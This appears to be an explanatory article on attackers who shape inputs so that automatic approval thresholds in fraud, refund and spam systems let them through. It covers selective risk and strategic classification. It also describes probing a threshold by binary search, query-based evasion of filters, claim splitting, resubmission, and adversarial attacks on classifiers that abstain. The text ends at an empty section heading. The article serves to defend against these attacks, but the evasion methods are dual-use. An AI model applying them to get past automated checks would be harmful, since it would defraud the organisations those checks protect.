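# Adversaries who shape inputs to pass an automatic approval threshold

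## How automatic approval by confidence works and why it can be attacked

Automatic approval by confidence lets an organisation handle more items than people can inspect, such as card payments, refund claims, loan applications or advertisements. A model gives each item an approval score, and a higher score means that the item looks safer. The organisation sets an approval threshold and approves every item that scores at or above it without human review. These items form the auto-approved set. Many fraud systems instead use a risk score, where a lower score means that the item looks safer, but the same reasoning applies.

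Automatic approval has a weakness even when the model is good. Someone who can change part of what the model sees may be able to raise a harmful item's score past the threshold without making the item less harmful. The result is called a shaped input, and nobody reads it because it was approved automatically.

### Approve, review or block

Few financial institutions use a single threshold. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes the layout as two cut-offs on a fraud score. The system approves events at or below the lower cut-off, blocks those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a review queue for an analyst. Researchers call this handoff abstention, deferral or rejection. "Rejection" here means that the model makes no decision on the item, whatever happens to it later.

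According to *Transaction risk prevention*, published by the payment company Stripe, its fraud tool Radar gives payments a risk score from 0 to 99 and by default blocks those that score 75 or more. Radar treats scores from 65 to 74 as elevated risk but allows the payments, though merchants on some plans can examine them in a review queue. For a merchant without the queue, Radar automatically approves payments that score up to 74. Stripe's *Radar risk settings* describes options that replace the fixed threshold for some customers with one that Stripe manages automatically, while the merchant chooses how strict the screening should be.

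The rule can also work in reverse, removing whatever scores above a threshold and leaving the rest alone. The adversary then aims just below the threshold instead of just above it. Meta, for example, bans an advertiser only when it is 95% certain of fraud.

Organisations accept unread approvals because they don't have enough people to review everything. An older Microsoft account, *How to fight the three biggest fraud threats in e-commerce purchases*, reports that 6% of transactions still triggered manual review after the company introduced machine learning. The company then built more models to reduce that share. Manual review is even harder on Pix, the instant-payment system of Brazil's central bank, which handled 5.94 billion transactions a month in 2025. Sending one in a thousand to an analyst would mean almost six million reviews a month. Pix transfers are also final, so any check has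 to happen before they settle. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of the system, models the transfer as settling by default if no analyst reviews it in time. Under one fixed rule in the simulation, 52% of alerts expired before review. Scheduling the same analyst hours to match the daily pattern of alerts cut this to 2%.

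*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) cites limited human capacity as the reason a model commonly screens every case while experts judge only those it flags. The experts therefore gain no experience with the automatically approved cases. The organisation learns about these cases late and mostly from outside, through disputes, investigations and chargebacks (card payments that a bank reverses).

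### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Suppose a retailer receives 100,000 refund claims a week. A model scores each claim between 0 and 1, and the approval threshold is 0.90. In an ordinary week, 80,000 claims score at least 0.90 and the retailer pays them unread. Staff review or refuse the other 20,000. Of the claims paid unread, 80 (0.1%) are bad.

Two quantities describe such a gate. Coverage is the share of items that the model decides by itself. Selective risk is the error rate among those items. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on models that abstain, defines both with a selection function g(x), which equals 1 if the model decides item x automatically and 0 if it abstains:

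coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

E means the average over all items, and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If we count only approval as an automatic decision, g(x) is 1 exactly when the score is at least 0.90. The retailer's coverage is then 80,000 / 100,000, or 0.8. The average of loss × g(x) is 80 / 100,000, or 0.0008, and dividing by 0.8 gives a selective risk of 0.001.

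Lowering the threshold raises coverage and, if the score tracks correctness, also raises selective risk. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, reports the counts for a model that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. The ranking uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

| Coverage | Images accepted | Wrong among them | Selective risk |
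|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% |
| 70% | 7,000 | 43 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 98 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 281 | 3.1% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 708 | 7.1% |

With a threshold chosen to target an error rate of at most 5%, the system accepted 8,482 images and got 174 of them wrong (2.05%). Plotting the error rate against the share of images accepted at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under this curve as a popular summary of how well a model abstains.

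Selective risk is an average over everything above the threshold, so even without an adversary it can stay low while many of the items nearest the threshold are wrong. On this curve, going from 80% to 90% coverage adds 1,000 images and 183 errors, so about 18% of the newly accepted images are wrong, but the selective risk of the whole accepted set is still only 3.1%.

Calibration is a separate property. A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 90% of claims scored at 0.90 are sound. The retailer's score is not calibrated. In an ordinary week, its threshold band, the range from 0.90 to 0.92 just above the threshold, holds 4,000 claims and only 10 of them are bad, so 99.75% are sound. This does little harm to a gate, provided somebody has measured the error rate above the threshold directly. Standard corrections can make the scores match the frequencies, but Rabanser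 points out that a correction that keeps scores in the same order cannot repair a wrong ordering. If a bad claim is scored above good ones, it stays above them after recalibration.

### When a review is worth its cost

The classic method for setting a threshold is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on the problem from the 1950s. It assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct decision, 1 to a wrong one and c to abstaining. If the most likely label has probability p, choosing it carries an average penalty of 1 − p. The model should therefore decide when 1 − p is less than c, or equivalently when p is above 1 − c, and abstain otherwise. With c = 0.2, the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the model decides when p is above 0.8. With two labels, abstaining can help only if c is below 0.5, because guessing at random has an average penalty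 of 0.5.

Wrongly paying a claim and wrongly refusing one seldom cost the same. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) accounts for this with a version of the rule that divides the cost of abstaining by the cost of the possible error. If a review costs $3 and a wrongly paid refund costs $300 (invented prices), the retailer should approve a claim unread when its chance of being bad is below 3 / 300, or 1%. Claims in the threshold band have a 0.25% chance of being bad, well under that limit. Reviewing all 4,000 of them would cost $12,000 and save at most $3,000.

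*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only when the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. The 2020 paper on rejection partly answers this objection. The rule needs only the side of the cut-off on which an item falls, so with a cut-off of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. This helps the designer, but it helps an adversary just as much, because a claim only has to fall on the approval side of the cut-off.

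### The items in the validation did not react

The retailer looked at past claims, found that very few of those scoring above 0.90 were bad, and made that score the threshold for automatic approval. All its figures come from claims filed by people who were not aiming for 0.90. Using the threshold on next week's claims assumes that people will keep filing the same kind of claims.

Automatic approval can exceed its error budget even without an adversary. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested the common practice of choosing the loosest threshold whose error rate on past data stays within a budget. With 200 past examples and a budget of 5%, the error rate on new data exceeded the budget in 49% to 73% of their synthetic trials. Methods with a statistical guarantee avoided this, but only while new items came from the same mixture as the old.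 In a test on AI-generated images with a single threshold, the rate of fakes among accepted images was 0–2% for two of the image generators and 23–30% for two others. These differences were accidental, but an adversary would deliberately send only items from the group where the threshold works worst.

Deliberately altering inputs can defeat a confidence threshold almost completely. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested an ordinary image classifier with a threshold set to reject at most 5% of its correct answers. On unaltered images, the threshold raised accuracy from 95.36% overall to 98.40% among the images that passed. On images altered to mislead the model, accuracy was 0.22% before filtering and 0.18% after. A model trained on altered images did better, but filtering only raised its accuracy from 53.58% to 57.23%.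 These were laboratory attacks on small images, and a person filing refund claims has far less control over the input. Still, they show that the reliability of high confidence on ordinary inputs is no evidence of its reliability on inputs shaped to mislead the model.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem of predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of later work, gives the example of a bank that grants a loan when the predicted risk of default is below a threshold. Customers respond by changing their payment patterns, and the correlations that the model learned from past borrowers no longer hold. In the survey's notation, deploying a model with parameters θ leads to a new distribution of data, D(θ). The bank's losses come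 from D(θ), but its validation report measures error on the initial distribution. Retraining on the new data leads to another deployment and another reaction. The survey connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, but it also covers reactions that involve no intent to deceive. For example, drivers who all follow a navigation system onto the fastest road can make it slow. Fraudsters do intend to deceive, and *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* (Nanduri, Jia and colleagues) lists changing fraud patterns among the main causes of failing risk models.

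Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) apply the same reasoning to abstention in *When In Doubt, Abstain*. The usual rule, which assumes that nobody manipulates the inputs, is to abstain whenever the expected loss from deciding exceeds the loss from abstaining. In their model, applicants can spend resources to look different without becoming different. Those who game the system move exactly to the threshold, since going further uses more resources and gains nothing. An organisation that expects this should abstain at least as much as it would without manipulation, and in their simulations the best threshold was consistently higher. When manipulation took almost no resources, abstention hardly reduced the damage.

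Raising the threshold also worsens results on ordinary items. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that widening the range in which a model abstains lowers its errors under attack but raises the share of ordinary items that it gets wrong or leaves undecided. The proof assumes that the attacked items don't change as the range widens. If an adversary could adjust them to pass the new threshold, errors under attack would fall by less, while results on ordinary items would worsen just as much.

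### Four hundred shaped claims

Now let an attacker add 400 shaped claims to the retailer's week, all of them bad and all scoring between 0.90 and 0.92.

| | Ordinary week | With shaped claims |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approved claims | 80,000 | 80,400 |
| Bad claims among them | 80 | 480 |
| Selective risk | 0.1% | about 0.6% |
| Claims in the threshold band | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| Bad claims in the band | 10 | 410 |
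| Error rate in the band | 0.25% | about 9.3% |

Coverage hardly moves, from 80% to 80.1%, so a manager who watches the weekly approval rate would notice nothing. Selective risk rises sixfold, but at the invented prices of $3 per review and $300 per bad approval, it is still under the 1% at which review becomes worthwhile. The auto-approved set as a whole therefore still looks worth approving unread. But the band is worth reviewing, because checking its 4,400 claims would cost $13,200 and, if the reviewers caught every bad one, would save $123,000.

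A calibration check would also mislead. About 91% of the claims in the band are now sound, which matches their scores of 0.90 to 0.92, so the score looks better calibrated there during the attack than before it. The match is a coincidence of these numbers, but it shows that good calibration does not rule out an attack.

The model and its validation report have not changed, and the reported error rate of 0.1% above the threshold is still correct for the claims in the validation data. More evidence of the same kind would not show how many newly approved items are bad. Deng proves that all the scores seen to date, together with every known outcome, are compatible both with none of those items being bad and with all of them being bad. To promise any limit on current risk, an organisation has to add an assumption about how far outcomes can have changed since the last ones it could check.

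## How an attacker learns the threshold and why inputs land just above it

All 400 shaped claims in the retailer's bad week scored between 0.90 and 0.92. Whoever filed them knew roughly where the threshold was and had some way to raise a claim's score above it. An outsider can learn the threshold and raise scores without seeing the model.

### What the attacker knows

Sometimes the attacker knows the rule because the organisation has published it, or because the law requires some explanation of automated decisions, as the European Union's data protection regulation does. In other cases only a few people learn the rule. Colombia used a poverty score to decide which households could receive welfare benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that a sharp jump in the distribution of scores appeared exactly at the eligibility threshold when local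 officials received the scoring algorithm. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians did much of the manipulation. Such a pile-up at a threshold is called bunching.

Private firms mostly keep their rules secret. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) argues that secrecy is a weak defence because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. In Germany, a crowdsourced project collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. People also use old rules to guess current ones. For example, many universities publish the cut-offs from past admission rounds, and applicants assume that this year's will be similar.

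An attacker with no leak and no published rule still has past decisions, both their own and those of people they know.

### What a yes or a no gives away

Suppose an attacker could file refund claims with any score they chose and see whether the retailer paid each one automatically. The first claim scores 0.5. The retailer doesn't pay it automatically, so the threshold must be higher. The attacker tries 0.75 and then 0.875, with the same result. The retailer automatically pays the fourth claim, at 0.9375, so the threshold is between 0.875 and 0.9375. Each result halves the remaining interval, so its width is 1/2ⁿ after n claims, or about 0.001 after ten. If the threshold is 0.90, the interval after ten claims runs from 0.8994 to 0.9004, even though the retailer has never disclosed a score.

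Real systems are harder to search. Six of those ten claims fall short of the threshold and go to staff, who may close the account before the tenth. Answers can also be noisy. If one in ten is wrong at random, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%, and a single wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half. The attacker can repeat each question, but that takes more claims. If each answer takes a week, the search lasts ten weeks, and the retailer may retrain its model in the meantime. The biggest obstacle is that customers control the score only indirectly, by submitting a photograph, a reason and an order history, which the model turns into a score by a formula they don't know.

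Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, took up this last problem. Computer scientists had already studied how to learn a classifier by queries, and Lowd and Meek adapted the question to an attacker who only wants to get past it. Earlier work on such attackers had assumed that they knew the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with one message that a spam filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can then send more messages and see what happens to each. The attacker also has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and every departure from it has a cost:

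a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the message sent, xᵢ* is its value in the ideal message, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. The attacker wants the cheapest message that gets through. Lowd and Meek asked whether the number of queries stays manageable as the number of features grows. (Formally, it must not grow faster than a polynomial.)

An attacker can provably evade a linear filter, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, with much less knowledge than copying the filter would take. If the features are continuous, the attacker can vary one at a time to estimate its weight, then change only the feature that moves the total most for the effort involved. If the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word appears, even finding out whether a given feature matters can be computationally intractable. The attacker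 can still find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum effort.

Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and ran their attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000 across these combinations. In more than half of the successful runs, the message found was within 17% of the best possible for the attacker. The search failed to start in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

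A spammer can send 9,000 messages to a test account for almost nothing, but someone filing refund claims would need a purchase for each one. Lowd and Meek designed their algorithms to be easy to analyse, so an attacker who knows the field could use far fewer queries. They left open how well the attack works when the answers are noisy, when the filter is often retrained, or when the attacker can only watch. Most approval gates present at least one of these difficulties.

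### The cheapest winning point

Once the attacker has an idea of the rule, the remaining question is how far to move. Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game in which the organisation first publishes a classifier f and each person then responds to it. A person whose true features are x presents the features z that maximise

f(z) − c(x, z)

where f(z) is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, z) is the cost of making x look like z. Going from rejection to acceptance gains 2, so a rejected person moves only if some accepted point costs less than 2 to reach, and then chooses the cheapest such point. Economists call this a best response.

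The retailer's scores put the model on a line. Suppose that a refund is worth $300, that raising a claim's score by 0.01 costs the attacker $20, and that staff refuse every bad claim they see. A bad claim that would naturally score 0.80 has these options:

| Score after alteration | Cost of alteration | Refund | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (unchanged) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.89 | $180 | $0 | −$180 |
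| 0.90 | $200 | $300 | $100 |
| 0.95 | $300 | $300 | $0 |

An attacker who stops below 0.90 wastes the effort, and one who goes above it spends more without getting a larger refund. The same is true for every bad claim with a natural score between 0.75 and 0.90, so they all end up at 0.90. Attackers leave claims at 0.75 or below unchanged, because reaching the threshold would cost at least as much as the refund. Claims already above 0.90 don't need changing.

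An attacker who is unsure of the threshold leaves a margin. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study people who know only a range of possible rules and change their inputs only if they can satisfy every rule in that range. If the retailer revealed only that its threshold lay between 0.88 and 0.92, such attackers would aim for 0.92, and those who couldn't reach it would leave their inputs unchanged. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding only the threshold in this way works like making inputs harder to change. It deters some people, but it cannot raise the best accuracy the organisation could achieve.

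An organisation that can predict these responses can allow for them. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example with scores from 1 to 100 in which everyone at 50 or above is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score costs a third per point. If the threshold is 52, applicants at 50 and 51 gain by moving up to it. An applicant at 49 stays put, because the three extra points would cost as much as acceptance is worth. The classifier therefore accepts all the qualified applicants and no others, but those at 50 and 51 bear a cost to get in.

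Raising the threshold works only when attackers can't profitably raise their scores by much, so it fails for the retailer. The retailer's attackers can profitably raise a score by almost 0.15, so keeping out every bad claim that naturally scores below 0.90 would take a threshold of about 1.05, which is above the top of the scale.

### When the alteration spoils the item

Some changes would get an item approved but reduce or destroy its value to the attacker. A spam message that links to malware may pass the filter once the link is removed, but it no longer serves its purpose. Hardt and colleagues count this lost value as part of c(x, z). An attacker who has to reduce a $300 refund claim to $40 to get it approved loses $260, in addition to any effort spent disguising the claim.

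They tested the idea on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers would find it hard to remove web addresses, phone numbers and other contact details, but easy to add words or capital letters. In simulations, a classifier built on these assumptions beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming, and it kept its advantage when the assumptions were partly wrong. The assumptions were rough guesses and no real spammers responded to the classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how spammers would behave. It does suggest that a gate should rely on features an attacker can't change without giving up the intended harm.

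### Four ways across

The formula describes one person altering one item. In practice there are at least four ways across a threshold, and they leave different traces.

The attacker can change the content, as spammers do when they pad a message with innocent words. A reviewer who looked at the message would see the padding.

Misreporting a field changes only the record, not the item it describes. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, to look poorer. A reviewer can catch such a lie only by comparing the form with the facts.

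An attacker can split a claim without saying anything false about any single piece. Suppose a $900 claim would score 0.80, but three $300 claims for parts of the same order would each score 0.91. All three pass, because a model that scores each claim separately doesn't account for the total. If each extra claim takes effort, the attacker will use as few pieces as possible and make each as large as can still pass, so the pieces also land just above the threshold.

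Resubmission relies on luck, so the attacker doesn't need to know the threshold. Students retake university entrance tests, and loan officers have re-entered an applicant's details until the score cleared the cut-off. If random variation gives a bad item a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The noise that disrupts a search by halving makes resubmission work. The obvious defence is to link the attempts and limit their number.

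### Gaming and honest improvement

Some people cross a threshold honestly. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) distinguishes improvement, which changes a person's true features, from gaming, which changes only what the organisation observes. In the paper's lending example, an applicant can raise their income or inflate it on the form. They can earn a credential but not fake one, and they can only misstate their assets.

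The same applicant may earn the credential or fake the asset figure, depending on which costs less. In the example, earning the credential costs 0.6 and faking the asset figure costs 0.2. Getting caught costs another 2, counting both the lost loan and the penalty. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If the lender keeps the same scoring rule but detects 40% of fakes, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

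Some behaviour falls between lying and real improvement. Hardt and colleagues imagine a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who fill the attic with unread books have not lied, but their children are no better prepared. The test is whether the outcome the organisation cares about improves along with the score.

A fraudulent refund claim can't become a good one, but an honest customer can raise a sound claim's score from 0.88 to 0.91 by adding a clearer photograph, which helps both sides. So bunching above a threshold shows that people are responding to it, but not how many of them are dishonest.

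### The price of opacity

Secrecy looks like the natural answer to all this, but it also keeps honest people from knowing what the organisation wants to see. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measured the effect on accuracy. Their firm uses a classifier f designed for people who know the rule and respond to it. It then keeps f secret, so people respond to an estimate f̂ that they have learned from past decisions. The price of opacity is the difference between the two error rates:

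price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The first term is the firm's error rate when people respond to their estimate of the rule, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the true rule.

In Braverman and Garg's example, the threshold is 52 but applicants believe it is 51. Those at 50 move up to 51, those at 51 stay there, and the firm rejects them all, although they are qualified and would have reached 52 if they had known the true threshold. The true rule and the rule they believe in differ only at a score of 51, but this small misunderstanding has a large effect because applicants gather at that score. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result changes because of such a misunderstanding goes from acceptance to rejection.

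A simulation of applicants used 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. Keeping the approval rule secret lowered the firm's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few past decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had little information, the firm refused roughly half of the creditworthy ones who would have got a loan under an open rule.

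Hiding the rule can also improve accuracy, if most of the people who misjudge it are unqualified and therefore fail to reach the threshold. This may well be true of an anti-fraud gate, because many of those trying hardest to pass it are the people it should stop.

In a field experiment in Kenya with 1,557 people, Björkegren and colleagues found that keeping the rule secret helped. Their app paid participants if their phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner. Revealing the rule reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average, and that of models designed to withstand manipulation by about 8%. These participants changed their behavior for real money, whereas the Prosper applicants' changes were only simulated. But the participants were paid to look like somebody else, so we can learn little from the experiment about qualified applicants who need to know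 the rule to meet it.

Secrecy can also lead to more mistakes when people rely on old rules. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model applicants who respond to a weighted average of past classifiers, where each classifier counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. In the worst case, hiding the current classifier can multiply the organisation's mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9. This bound assumes deterministic rules and the least favourable sequence of applicants, so an ordinary lender would probably do better. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, consider rules drawn at random instead.

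How well a secret threshold protects against fraud depends on whether fraudsters or customers learn it faster. A fraud ring with a hundred accounts sees far more decisions than a customer who files one claim a year, so the ring may work out the threshold sooner.

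## Attacks on classifiers that can abstain

To raise a bad refund claim's score, an attacker has to mislead the model that computes it. Most research on such attacks has used image classifiers, where researchers can measure exactly how much each pixel has changed. They call a slightly altered image that misleads a model an adversarial example. A model that can abstain has an extra chance to stop an adversarial example, because it can decline to classify it.

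### Wrong and accepted

A wrong label on an altered image is enough to defeat a classifier that must always answer, but if the classifier can abstain, the attacker must also get it to accept that label. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) therefore define two error rates in *Playing it Safe*. Adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker can alter, within a limit ε, so that the model gives a wrong label and doesn't abstain. Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong or abstains on. A model that always abstains has an adversarial error of 0% and a natural error of 100%, so each rate is hard to interpret without the other.

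An attack that ignores abstention stops once the label changes, when the image has barely crossed the boundary between two labels. The model's confidence in such images is usually low, so a confidence threshold rejects many of them. An attacker who knows about the threshold keeps changing the image until the model assigns high confidence to the wrong label. Pang and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Across three defences, fooling the classifier and also getting a high acceptance score took pixel changes 2.1 to 2.6 times as large as fooling the classifier alone. Abstention therefore makes the attack harder, but a test that uses only the smaller changes overstates the protection, because an informed attacker would not send those images.

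In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods with attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. Tramèr (2022) found in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that most of the detection defences he surveyed had still been tested only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector.

Even attacks designed for the abstain option vary widely in strength. Laidlaw and Feizi ran six of them against each of their models. Against one model, the weakest attack succeeded on 10.2% of images, the strongest on 22.3%, and at least one of the six on 28.2%. Testing with only the weakest would have found about a third of these vulnerable images, and a seventh attack might have found more. Results for CCAT, a defence that trains a model to be unsure about altered images, also depend on the attack. In tests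 by Pang and colleagues, 52% of its accepted answers were correct under a standard attack, but only 34% were correct under an attack that tried each wrong label in turn, with the same limit on pixel changes.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr proved that detecting an altered image is almost as hard as labelling it correctly, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

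Suppose a detector is robust at distance 8, by any measure of distance between images, meaning that it accepts the original image and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within distance 8. We can use this detector to build a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance 4.

The classifier runs the detector on the image it receives, which an attacker may have moved by up to 4. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within 4 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

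The resulting label is always correct. The received image is at most 4 from the original, and the search goes at most 4 further, so any image it finds is within 8 of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. The search always finds an accepted image, because the detector accepts the original, which is within 4 of the received image. In general, a detector robust at distance ε gives a classifier robust at ε/2, with an error rate no higher than the detector's. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

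Conversely, we can turn a classifier robust at distance 4 into a detector robust at distance 8 by rejecting any image within distance 4 of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector may reject more unaltered images, since its accuracy on them is only guaranteed to match the classifier's accuracy under attack.

Neither construction is practical, because searching all the neighbours of an image is intractable for a neural network. But the first one needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not computing power, limits robust classifiers today. Models trained on altered images (adversarial training) can already resist every attack on their CIFAR-10 training images but still fail on new ones. If he is right, a robust classifier would be a breakthrough even if it were too slow to use.

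That gives a way to check published claims. One detector for CIFAR-10 reportedly achieved 75% accuracy under attack at a distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. None of the 12 papers claimed such an advance. Another detector supposedly resisted changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could turn one digit into another.

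The theory closely fits the results for defences with mathematically guaranteed robustness. The best such classifier was accurate on 39% of images at a distance of 4 brightness levels out of 255, and the best such detector was accurate on 37% at a distance of 8.

The theorem doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. A large advance in one task would bring an advance in the other, and rejection still doubles the distance at which a classifier can reach a given accuracy. The theorem also doesn't cover changes that have no proper measure of distance, such as a sticker over part of a picture.

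The same reasoning works for a gate that only approves claims or sends them to review. Suppose the gate approves every unaltered sound claim and approves nothing within distance 8 of a bad claim. We can then call a claim sound if the gate approves anything within 4 of it, and bad otherwise. A sound claim altered by up to 4 is still within 4 of its approved original, so it counts as sound. If someone alters a bad claim by up to 4, everything within 4 of the result is within 8 of the original, so the gate approves none of it and the claim counts as bad. A retailer with a review queue therefore still has to solve the problem of telling sound claims from bad ones under attack.

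### Spoiling the ranking without changing a label

A gate's accuracy depends on how the model ranks its answers by confidence, as well as on the answers themselves. Suppose a model labels ten images, eight correctly, and is least confident about the two it gets wrong. If the gate accepts the eight most confident answers, all of them are correct. If an attacker moves the two wrong answers to the top of the ranking, the model is still right on eight images out of ten, but two of the eight accepted answers are wrong. A stricter gate that accepted only the top two answers would get both wrong.

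Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked the confidence scores of image classifiers. They change each image's pixels slightly to lower the model's confidence if it labels the image correctly, and to raise it if the label is wrong. If a change would alter the model's label, they halve the change and try again.

In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an attack changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of the brightness range. The accuracy of the model EfficientNetB0 stayed at 77.67%, but almost all of its 20% most confident answers were wrong. Its selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. This attack required full access to the model. In other tests, the attacker designed the changes on ten substitute models and queried the target only for its labels. With changes of up to 5%, average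 selective risk on five types of model rose from 7–9% to 30–46%, again with no loss of accuracy.

More elaborate measures of confidence didn't prevent the damage. Averaging five models, one of the more reliable methods on ordinary images, still had an average selective risk of 29% to 38% when the attacker lacked full access. One version of SelectiveNet, a network trained to decide when to abstain, had a selective risk of 0.67% at its chosen coverage, which an attack with full access raised to 8.29%. Adversarial training roughly halved the damage from very small changes but made no difference for changes of 0.5%, perhaps because it prepares a model for images that cross a decision boundary, and the images in this attack don't cross one.

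The full attack requires someone who can alter every input and knows which answers are wrong. A fraudster cannot lower the scores of honest customers, but they know their own claim is bad, and they need only the half of the attack that raises confidence in a wrong answer. Suppose a bad claim naturally scores 0.80. The model already rates it as probably sound, so the attacker only has to raise that confidence. If the retailer measures accuracy by whether each claim falls on the correct side of 0.5, moving this one to 0.90 doesn't change the result. Galil and El-Yaniv describe the same danger for a lender that watches its model's accuracy for signs of attack while someone raises the model's confidence in approving borrowers who will default.

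### Abstaining near the boundary

Many adversarial examples lie just across a boundary between labels, so a simple defence is to abstain on inputs near a boundary. Laidlaw and Feizi use an adversarially trained classifier and reject any image within distance γ of a boundary. They can't measure that distance directly, so they attack each incoming image, and the model abstains if the attack finds a change of at most γ that alters the label.

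They also prove how the choice of γ affects both kinds of error. For each unaltered image, take its distance to the nearest boundary, and count the distance as negative if the model labels the image wrongly. Let F(m) be the share of images for which this number is below m. Then:

natural error = F(γ)

adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ)

An attacker has to push an image across the boundary and a further γ beyond it to get a wrong answer accepted. If they can move an image by at most ε, this works only on images that started within ε − γ of the boundary. When ε is 8, raising γ from 0 to 4 reduces that distance from 8 to 4, but the model then abstains on every ordinary image within 4 of a boundary.

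Laidlaw and Feizi also tried a model called CARL, which learns where to abstain. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, with attacks that change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255.

| Defence | Correct on ordinary images | Abstains | Wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Abstains within 4 levels | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Abstains within 8 levels | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
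| CARL, moderate | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, strict | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

Both methods had to abstain on almost half of all ordinary images to bring adversarial error down to about 12%. Few organisations could review that many. CARL looks only slightly better than the fixed distance here, although it faced all six attacks and the fixed distance faced only one. Pang and colleagues later compared CARL with an adversarially trained model that used an ordinary confidence threshold, setting thresholds to reject at most 5% of correct answers. Under attack, 51.7% of the answers CARL accepted were correct, compared with 57.3% for the other model.

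Al Makdah and colleagues proved a trade-off between errors under attack and performance on ordinary inputs that holds wherever the designer has the classifier abstain. The trade-off follows almost directly from counting abstention as an error on ordinary inputs and a success on attacked ones. It means that the model sends more honest people to review, not that it gives more of them wrong answers.

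They also derive a condition for using abstention well when the input is a single number. Slightly widening the abstain region should prevent the same amount of adversarial error per unit of added ordinary error at every edge. If this ratio is higher at one edge than at another, the designer should widen the region there and narrow it elsewhere.

### Two checks instead of one

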